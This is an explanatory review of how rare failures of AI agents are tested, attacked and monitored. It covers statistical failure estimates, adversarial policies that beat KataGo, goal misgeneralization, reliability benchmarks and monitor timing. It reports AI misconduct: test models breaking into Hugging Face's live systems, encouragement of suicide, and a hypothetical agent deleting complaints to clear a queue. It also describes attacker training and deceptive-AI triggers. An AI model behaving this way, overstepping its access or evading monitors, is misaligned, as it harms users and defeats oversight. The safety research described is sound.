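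Xun and colleagues also tested two realistic behaviours, falsely claiming to have a body and directly encouraging suicide, which only an AI judge could recognise and which appeared in much longer answers. Every method did even worse on these than on the main tasks, although both behaviours occurred more than once in 5,000 answers and so were not especially rare. Even an explicit instruction to encourage suicide never produced that behaviour in the required 10% of answers. Some of the worse performance is due to length, because small errors add up over an answer, and an agent's record of its work can be far longer.

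### Counting the kinds of failure not yet seen

All these methods require the tester to define the failure in advance, or at least to collect examples of it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability that the next task will reveal a new kind of failure. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to a species they have not yet recorded.

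The classic way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. Suppose an agent fails in 12 different ways during 10,000 test tasks, and five of these occur only once. The estimated probability of a new kind of failure on the next task is 5 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably many others that by chance have not appeared yet.

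A developer who checks this figure after every test and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop because of luck. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. They applied it to records of real coding agents, and it gave tighter limits than a Good-Turing calculation corrected for repeated checks.

The method has the same statistical limit as plain testing. If no failure occurs in n tests, the probability of an unseen kind could still be about three in n. The method also ignores severity, so a new formatting error counts as much as a new way to destroy a database. And if a developer retrains the agent in response to failures, the earlier tests no longer describe the agent that the developer will release.

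### Where the estimates break down

A company that wants to release an agent rarely has a precisely defined failure, an automatic way to detect it, and test tasks that match future use. The table compares how well the methods work when each of these is missing.

| Method | A failure of unknown kind | No reliable automatic score | Use differs from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Can reveal it, if it occurs and someone recognises it | People must check every test | Result applies only to the tested mix of tasks |
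| Importance sampling from weaker agents (Uesato and colleagues) | Likely to miss it unless weaker agents failed the same way | Cannot learn where failures occur | Can adjust for a known change in starting conditions |
| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Cannot define an elicitation probability | Needs many scored answers per query | Untested, and probably too low if risky inputs become more common |
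| Importance sampling from an unsafe copy (Angell and colleagues) | Does not know which way to steer | Depends on an AI judge | Rewording alone can change the result by orders of magnitude |
| Limit on unseen failures (Li and colleagues) | Designed for this, but needs many tests | Can combine an AI judge with some human checks | Can adjust for a known change |

The methods that save the most tests rely on knowledge about the failure, so they help least when nobody has that knowledge. A developer can steer a model towards complying with harmful requests because people have long known to look for that failure. But if an agent deletes the wrong files only when a timeout, a reordered field and an unusual phrase occur together, nobody knows to look for that combination until it has happened. Random testing and Li and colleagues' method can detect it, but the number of tests they need grows roughly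 in proportion to its rarity.

Automatic scoring becomes less useful as failures become rarer. Suppose an agent fails disastrously in 1 of 100,000 tasks, and an AI judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. In a million tests, the judge flags about 1,000 harmless tasks and at most ten real disasters. If the developer counts every flag as a disaster, the estimated rate is about 100 times too high. People can correct this error by checking the flagged tasks, which takes a few weeks. Failures that the judge misses are harder to find because they are among the roughly 999,000 tasks it passed. To put an upper limit on how many it missed, people have to check a random sample of the passed tasks, and the rule of three applies again. If they check 3,000 and find no disasters, up to about 1 in 1,000 of the passed tasks could still be disasters.

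Some harm also appears too late for any judge to score. An agent that alters a backup schedule may cause no damage until someone needs the backup months later. Testers can look for the altered schedule instead, but only if they know that it matters. This delay is one reason to define hazards as system states, as Leveson does, since a missing backup is visible long before the loss.

Testing can itself be dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that importance sampling, which deliberately causes many failures, is dangerous if the failures are severe and the agent can affect the real world. Xun and colleagues cite a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI models being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testers can isolate the agent more thoroughly, but a simplified environment may leave out the connections through which failures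 spread.

Changes between testing and use are the most serious difficulty for agents that companies put to new purposes. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use results from one site to predict reliability at the other. An agent's failure rate also depends on the tasks it is given. If an input that always causes failure appears in one in a million test tasks but one in 1,000 tasks after a software update, it will cause failures 1,000 times as often, even though the agent's policy has not changed.

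A tester who knows how the mix of tasks will change can give more weight to those that will become common, and Li and colleagues extend their limit this way. But this correction cannot help if the important input never appeared in the tests, and in the example it would be absent from 100,000 random tests about 90% of the time. As a practical alternative, Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The estimate is then based on current tasks, but the company still has to act on it before the failure occurs.

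An opponent who discovers a situation that makes an agent fail can deliberately present it again and again, no matter how rarely it comes up in ordinary use. Researchers have done this to Go programs that play far better than any human.

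## Whether skill and adversarial training remove rare failures

Researchers have tested whether rare failures disappear as agents become more skilled, and whether training an agent on every failure testers can provoke eventually leaves none. They ran these tests in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Games and simulated robots suit this work because an attacker can play millions of rounds without harming anyone.

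### Skilled agents in unfamiliar situations

By 2018, agents could find their way through computer-generated 3D mazes as well as people could, on average. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for the maze layouts on which these agents did worst (*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*). The agents sometimes failed to find the goal even in simple mazes, so difficulty cannot explain the failures. More likely, the training mazes rarely included such layouts. Other agents, including some with very different network designs, also failed in these mazes, so a second agent would have been a poor backup.

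An opponent can steer an agent into such situations. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied a game in which a simulated humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. They froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker to beat it, using less than 3% as many training steps as the runner had. The new blocker, an example of an adversarial policy (an agent trained to make another agent fail), won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner responded with bad moves.

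To find out why this worked, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the runner's reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, but lost 78% of games against a normal blocker, up from 47%. The attacker had exploited the same information that helped the runner in ordinary games. Removing that input designs out the failure but considerably lowers average performance.

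Gleave and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which trains a policy on the situations that made it fail. The retrained runner could beat the blocker it had trained against. When the researchers repeated their attack, they found another blocker that beat it, this time by physically getting in its way. They thought this change of tactics was a hopeful sign, since further rounds of attack and retraining might protect the runner against a range of opponents.

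### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The runner's failures were easy to see, but an agent can also fail while performing smoothly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game where it had to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so training had not favoured the intended goal.

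In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new setting keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. In one game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. The agents trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

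Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach very bad states. It is also harder to monitor. Suppose a company trains an agent to clear a queue of customer complaints, and in training a complaint leaves the queue only when someone has resolved it. If the agent later gains permission to delete complaints, it might clear the queue by deleting unresolved ones. It would do this quickly and without error messages, so a monitor that checks for signs of confusion would miss the failure.

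More varied training can help. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often. But small variations are not always enough. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, the researchers varied the cheese's position within an area in one corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large. In a third game, agents that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simpler version of this game and traced the preference for colour to how the agents learned to detect the goal object.

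A developer who knows which two goals an agent might confuse can add training levels that separate them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) proposes finding such levels automatically by selecting those with high regret, which is the difference between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end of the level in only one level in 10,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01% of its average reward, so ordinary training gives it little incentive to change. But its regret on that one level is large, so the method would select that level often. This works only if the level generator can produce such a level.

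### How a weak player beats a superhuman program

The humanoids in Gleave and colleagues' experiments were less capable than people, so the results left open whether more skill would have protected them. Go provides a stronger test. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it, its liberties. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the experiments began, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

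In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies, but during the game it could only place stones or pass. It first succeeded by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. This strategy won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

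An attacker trained against the protected program found a different weakness. The attacker builds a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring with a few well-timed moves, but it does not detect the danger until too late. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly as information about them travels round the ring.

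This cyclic attack won all 1,000 games against KataGo with no search and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. KataGo did only somewhat better with far more search. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million, where each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, and it chose a losing move every time.

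The attacker was a weak Go player that even amateurs could beat. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A Go expert among the researchers learned the attacker's strategy from its games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on a popular Go server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

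KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often didn't show that it was losing until one move before the capture, so a monitor that relied on this estimate would have raised the alarm too late. Many players and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. They describe ring-shaped groups as very uncommon in normal play.

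### Three attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped beating the new networks when they used a moderate amount of search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

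Practice on known positions protected KataGo only against the known attack. After retraining, the attacker used a slight variation of its old strategy, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The retraining took 8% as much computing power as the defence. KataGo also had an unrelated weakness. It would needlessly give up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions would then stop it from recapturing.

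Their second defence took nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The final version beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. But a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender.

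The third defence was a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program reached the level of top human players, but a retrained attacker still beat it in 78% of games.

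| Defence | Defender's search (visits per move) | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 network | 4,096 | Original cyclic attack | 97% |
| Known positions, May 2023 network | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic attack | 47% |
| Known positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65% |
| Known positions, December 2023 network | 512 | New two-stone attack | 91% |
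| Known positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | New cyclic attack | 81% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | Same new attack | 4% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | Attacker from the ninth round | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic attack | 78% |

The defences did make attacks require more computation and, in some cases, succeed less often. But testing a defence against a single attacker can be misleading. The new attacker won only 4% of games against the nine-round defence at 4,096 visits, so a tester who used only that attacker might have concluded that moderate search had almost solved the problem. The attacker from the ninth round won 42% even at 65,536 visits, when the defender searched 16 times as much.

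Most of the successful attacks were versions of the same idea. A person who understands the danger to one ring can defend others just as easily, but the trained networks treated small changes in the ring or the stones inside it as new problems. Since changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) offers some support, describing how a self-play program learns from targets that its own play generates, so early mistakes can distort everything it learns later. An extra training signal based on the rule for perfect play solved the problem in one game where the standard method had failed, but nobody knows such a rule for Go.

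The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so they do not establish whether the current program still has the weakness. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and thought that training on enough different attacks might eventually work. The main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. A faster search would help, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, called MADRID, which looks for varied situations in which an agent fails and does not need to train an opponent.

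### Repairing one attack at a time

How long it takes to remove all the weaknesses depends on how much each repair covers. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) works this out for a system with N possible attacks. Suppose each test tries one of them at random, and each repair blocks only the attack that revealed the problem. When k attacks remain, a test finds one of them with probability k/N, so the next discovery takes N/k tests on average. The expected total is therefore

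N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For 1,000 attacks this comes to about 7,500 tests, including 1,000 to find the last attack. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair removes a whole family, about 29 tests are enough. The rule against early passing removed a whole family, because it blocked every version of the trick. Adversarial training on rings was closer to repairing one attack at a time. A developer can decide what a written rule covers, but has much less control over how far a neural network generalises from its training examples.

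Broader training can sometimes remove a weakness that developers have not identified. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simulated person could make a robot fail just by moving in certain ways within its view. The effect disappeared when the simulated person wandered over more of the available space during training. The researchers doubted that such coverage would be feasible in more complex settings.

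More recent experiments have also produced partial protection. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training a language model alongside an attacker that learns to elicit harmful answers. The success rates of attacks adapted to the model fell from 45–62% to 7–25%, depending on the type of attack. The highest remaining rate was for an attack unlike the human-readable prompts that the training had focused on. Even at 7%, someone who tried to get ten different harmful answers and needed only one would succeed about half the time, if the attempts were independent.

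In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attacking and defending agents repeatedly revised their programs for a simulated humanoid robot. For example, the defender set limits on plausible sensor readings, and the attacker learned to falsify readings by amounts just below those limits. Without a defence, 30 of 40 attacks stopped the robot from reaching its goal. In 90 runs of those attacks against a defence, the robot reached its goal 11 times.

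The other ten attacks did not stop an undefended robot, but the robot failed in 16 of the 30 runs that combined these attacks with a defence. It succeeded in all eight runs with a defence and no attack. Some of the failures may be due to chance, but they fit Perrow's warning that safeguards can cause accidents.

### What a worst-case score establishes

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) also improves training for robots that receive slightly false sensor readings. Its method, Advis, calculates how far false readings within a set limit could push the robot's actions. It then reweights ordinary training runs to estimate how the robot would do if it took the worst of those actions, and trains the robot to improve that estimate. Advis does not need a separate attacker during training.

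They tested each agent against 2,328 trained attackers, while earlier studies had typically used between 30 and about 200. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent often produced weak ones against another, so a small set of attackers can make an agent look safer than it is. The table compares Advis with whichever of the other five methods scored highest when the sensors were accurate.

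| Simulated robot | Best other method, accurate sensors | Same method, worst attack | Advis, accurate sensors | Advis, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,666 | −89 | 4,781 | 4,111 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,600 | 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 6,403 | 185 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

A developer who chose the agent with the best ordinary score would have picked a less robust one in all three cases, and the least robust one in two of them. Advis had somewhat lower ordinary performance but a much better worst case, although its score on Walker2d still fell by more than half under attack. Andam and colleagues recommend measuring an agent's average score against the strongest few per cent of attackers. In one of their comparisons, both the mean and the median over all attackers ranked an agent with catastrophic failures above the most robust one.

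The lowest score in such a test reflects only the attackers that were tried, and a better attacker might do more damage. The scores also cover only false readings within the chosen limit, not a broken joint or a new kind of task. Each score is an average over the middle half of 1,000 episodes, which leaves out the worst quarter. A robot could therefore fall over in 200 of those episodes without lowering its "worst-case" score. The test measures how much a persistent attacker can harm typical performance, not how often the robot fails disastrously.

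### Attacked failures and unprompted ones

The main objection to all this evidence is that an attacker may find situations that would never arise otherwise. An attack shows how likely an agent is to fail in a situation, but not how common that situation is. The cyclic attack won 97% of its games against KataGo, but KataGo could still lose only one ordinary game in a million in the same way.

Some of the experiments support the objection. Gleave and colleagues tested their humanoids against opponents that moved at random or lay limp, which were strange but not designed to exploit any weakness. These opponents won less than 1% of games in two of the three contests with reported results, and between 30% and 50% in the third, a penalty shootout. Most of the agents could evidently cope with unfamiliar behaviour unless someone had optimised it against them.

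In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) compared deliberate attacks with random failures more directly. A program played simplified poker while some of its legal moves became unavailable, much as a software agent might lose access to a service. In the largest game, its average score per hand was −0.09 with all its moves, −0.63 when moves disappeared at random and −3.00 when a trained attacker chose which to remove. The score under attack was 4.8 times as bad as the score under random removal, compared with 2.2 times in the smallest version of the game. Random removal still lowered the score, but an estimate based on the attack would have greatly exaggerated the harm.

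An attack that depends on precise details can work every time and still be extremely unlikely to happen by accident. Suppose an attack on a robot works only if ten sensors each err in a particular direction for 20 steps in a row. If every error is independently equally likely to go either way, chance will produce that sequence about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts, which is too rare to worry about.

An attack is better evidence about ordinary use when it works across a wide range of situations that people can describe. The cyclic attack does not require an exact sequence of moves, humans can carry it out, and it has beaten several other Go programs. People can recognise the ring of stones involved, so they can also look for such rings in ordinary games. If a million ordinary games contained 200 in which a ring was in danger, and KataGo misjudged half of them, the weakness would affect about one game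 in 10,000. Nobody would have known to look for rings without the attack, but the estimate comes from ordinary games.

Some failures found by search need no attacker. The starting positions from which Uesato and colleagues' humanoid fell also occur in normal use, so those falls could have happened without one. Langosco and colleagues caused a failure just by moving a coin. Wang and colleagues also list weaknesses that Go programs show in ordinary games. One involves ladders, a pattern that beginners learn early, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. KataGo's developer dealt with it by giving the network the output of a separate program that works out whether the stones can escape. Like the rule against early passing, this was possible because the developer knew exactly what the problem was.

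A situation can also become more common once people know about it. After Wang and colleagues published their attack, online players found further ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and the developer added some of them to its training. An agent that reads emails or web pages from strangers is similarly exposed, because anyone who would benefit from a mistake can send it the input that causes one. The distinction between failures caused by an attacker and ordinary failures matters much more for an agent that works only on a company's internal files. Its developer needs to measure how consistently it performs when nobody is trying to make it fail.

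## Whether today's AI agents are becoming more dependable

Most benchmarks run each task once, so they cannot distinguish an agent that always solves a task from one that usually does. Researchers have begun to repeat tasks and count how often every attempt succeeds. Newer agents are more dependable than older ones by these measures, but they have improved less than their average scores suggest.

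### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. It suits customer service less well, because an airline can't issue a refund several times and keep the best result.

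If an agent succeeds at task i with probability pᵢ, its pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ across tasks. Two agents with the same average score of 90% can therefore have very different pass^8 scores. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%, while one that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task n times and count the successes, c. They divide the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. If six of eight runs succeed, the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%.

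*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks in one attempt, but its pass^8, the rate at which it succeeded in all eight attempts at a task, was only 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

An agent's average success rate can also stay level while its results on individual tasks change. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore tracks which tasks an agent starts to solve in every run after a change, and which it no longer solves in every run.

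### Two years of agents compared

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest comparison of older and newer agents. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used tasks from *τ-bench*'s airline section and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded it in five ways, and made services fail with a probability of 20%. They scored the agents with twelve metrics in four groups.

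| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same types of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Little |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives service faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models already cope with faults and formats; modest gains on rewording |
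| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matches success rates better; on GAIA it is no better at singling out failures |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

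Part of this gap may come from how the researchers define consistency. They score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on it, so an agent that always fails a task gets the maximum score of 1. If a newer model solves a hard task 60% of the time and its predecessor never did, the newer model scores 0.04 on that task and the older one scores 1, although most users would prefer the newer model. The definition does not explain why agents that succeed on a GAIA question can fail when someone rewords it.

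The overall score also omits safety, the dimension most relevant to rare disasters, because averaging could hide catastrophic failures. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate constraint, so good scores elsewhere cannot offset a decline in it. Their finding that reliability has barely improved therefore does not cover rule violations, which became noticeably rarer. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and serious violations were rare.

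That improvement is encouraging, but the evidence for it is limited. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, which left 26 tasks with five ordinary runs each, or 130 runs per model. By the rule of three, a model with no serious violation in 130 independent runs could still commit one in as many as 1 of every 43 runs. The true upper limit is higher because five runs of the same task are not independent samples of what customers might ask. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the violations and could have missed some.

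Rabanser and colleagues also defend measuring reliability separately, against the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that is always right needs no separate measure, but reply that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Very easy questions are one way to see what happens as models get closer to always being right.

### Easy questions asked repeatedly

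*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers each question correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

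The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but they passed an average of 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) of question families. All five answered every question in every family correctly at least once in four attempts, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led, scoring 97.8% on one attempt and passing 92.4% of question families. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would have passed only about 70% of families. Its mistakes were therefore concentrated in a few families, which makes them easier to find and avoid than if they were spread evenly across its work.

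These results probably overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five leading models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts in May or June 2026. Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the originals correctly on one attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores on the whole exam.

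Astra's score six months later suggests that models have become more dependable on such questions, but the way the questions were chosen exaggerates the progress. Five models each tried every candidate question four times, and one chance mistake in those 20 answers was enough to put a question in the exam. Some of the original models would therefore score higher on a second try even if they had not changed.

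The exam also differs from an agent's work because models answered in a single turn without tools. Misreading images accounted for 73% of their wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This weakness matters for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, but much less for agents that edit a database through typed commands.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates compound over an agent's many steps. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, a task of 23 steps fails more often than not. Agents correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic for errors they can notice and undo, but it holds for those they can't undo, such as a deletion with no backup.

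### Random and systematic errors

Repeated runs can also reveal whether a model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose an agent passes a software test 90% of the time, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. Its average score is 0.9, which is 0.1 short of perfect, so its squared bias is 0.01. Its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. These add up to a total error of 0.1, of which 90% is random. An agent that always passes nine tests in ten and always fails the other has the same total error, but none of it is random.

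The researchers put each question at least 30 times to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more random, although this trend was noisy.

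Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their paper defines "incoherent" technically, to mean random error, but draws conclusions that depend on the word's ordinary meaning. The arithmetic of rare failures supports this objection. If an agent fails a given test with probability f, the random share of its error is 1 − f. If an agent carries out a careful, harmful plan in one run out of 1,000, its error would count as 99.9% random, however coherent its behaviour was in that run.

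Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied to critics that a deceptive AI would show up as systematic error, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true of an AI that does so whenever it gets a particular input, but researchers would miss the problem if they left that input out of the test, even with 30 runs of every other question.

The link with reasoning length is also uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing longer and shorter runs of the same question. The longer runs still had a larger random share of error, at similar accuracy. It remains unexplained why a model sometimes takes longer over the same question.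 The models also date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Whether errors come from variance or bias affects which remedy will work. When the researchers averaged several answers to a question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. A company can likewise ask an agent for ten drafts of a database migration and compare them, which would expose a mistake that appears in one draft but not one that appears in all ten. The drafts need to be compared before the agent runs any of them, because there may be no way to undo its actions.

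Some current failures are clearly systematic. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents analytical tasks with several stages, in which the right decision may be to go ahead, divert or stop. Of the tasks where it should go ahead, GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly in at least one of three attempts on 54%, and in all three on 31%. But it failed every attempt on the 18 tasks where it should divert, so running it again would not have helped.

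### From one in a hundred to one in 100,000

These studies measure failures that happen about once in ten or once in a hundred attempts. Even if a model had a perfect record, we would learn little from them about much rarer failures. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected 15 popular benchmarks so that a reliable model should score 100%, which left 3,000 questions. The table applies the rule of three to the number of answers or runs in each test.

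| Test | Answers or runs per model | Highest failure rate compatible with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks (Rabanser and colleagues) | 130 | about 1 in 43 |
| GAIA (Rabanser and colleagues) | 825 | about 1 in 275 |
| Corrected benchmarks | 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Humanity's First Exam, six answers per question | 3,264 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Needed to support a claim of 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

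The limits are optimistic for tests that repeat the same tasks. Faulty answer keys cause another problem as agents improve. If 1% of the keys are wrong, a perfect agent scores 99%. If an agent fails on 1 task in 100,000, false failures outnumber real ones by about 1,000 to 1, which makes the real ones hard to find.

Astra's error rate of 2.2% would have to halve about 11 times to reach 1 in 100,000, which would take five and a half years if it halved every six months. That estimate is uncertain because it extends the trend across a 2,200-fold drop, and forecasts of rare language model behaviours from small samples have often been wrong by a factor of ten or more.

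The forecast could also fit every measurement and still be wrong about disasters. Suppose an agent makes ordinary mistakes on 2% of tasks, and developers halve this rate every year. Suppose also that one task in 100,000 contains a trigger that makes the agent delete a database, and that training does not affect this. After five years the agent fails on about 0.06% of tasks, almost exactly as the trend predicts, but it deletes databases as often as before. A weakness of this kind persisted in KataGo, even though it plays Go far better than any human.

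Extending a trend from minor failures to serious ones is more reasonable when both have the same cause. An agent that miscalculates refunds might overpay one customer by $10 and another by $10,000 through the same arithmetic error. If better models make half as many small errors, they probably make about half as many large ones too. A developer could check this by recording the size of every wrong refund across several generations of models. The developer could not use refund errors to predict a failure with a different cause, such as a rare combination of a timeout and a garbled reply.

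Even if agents do fail less often at each step, each task may be no safer, because companies give better agents longer tasks. *Beyond pass@1* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of the tasks these models can complete doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024. If an agent becomes half as likely to fail at each step but its tasks have twice as many steps, its chance of failing on a task hardly changes.

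Companies are also giving agents more tasks. If each Codex user kept assigning the same number of tasks throughout the first half of 2026 while the number of users rose more than fivefold, the chance of a disaster per task would have had to fall by more than 80% to keep the expected number of disasters per day from rising.

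## What a monitor can catch, and what it misses

Even if an agent's policy will sometimes fail, a company may be able to stop the failure before it does harm. Monitoring for this requires an observable sign of failure, a rule that recognises the sign, and enough time for a person or program to act. Some failures give no sign or leave too little time to act. For the rest, the rule has to pick out a few dangerous actions from a great many harmless ones.

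### Time to act

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a monitor for robots as a function that turns everything the robot has observed and done so far into a single score. The score measures how much the run differs from successful ones, and the alarm goes off when the score first exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures and catches them sooner, but it also raises more false alarms.

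An alarm can prevent harm only if

detection time + decision time + intervention time < time to harm

Detection time runs from the start of the failure to the alarm. Decision time runs from the alarm until a person or program chooses a response, and intervention time runs from that choice until the response takes effect. Time to harm runs from the start of the failure until nobody can undo the damage.

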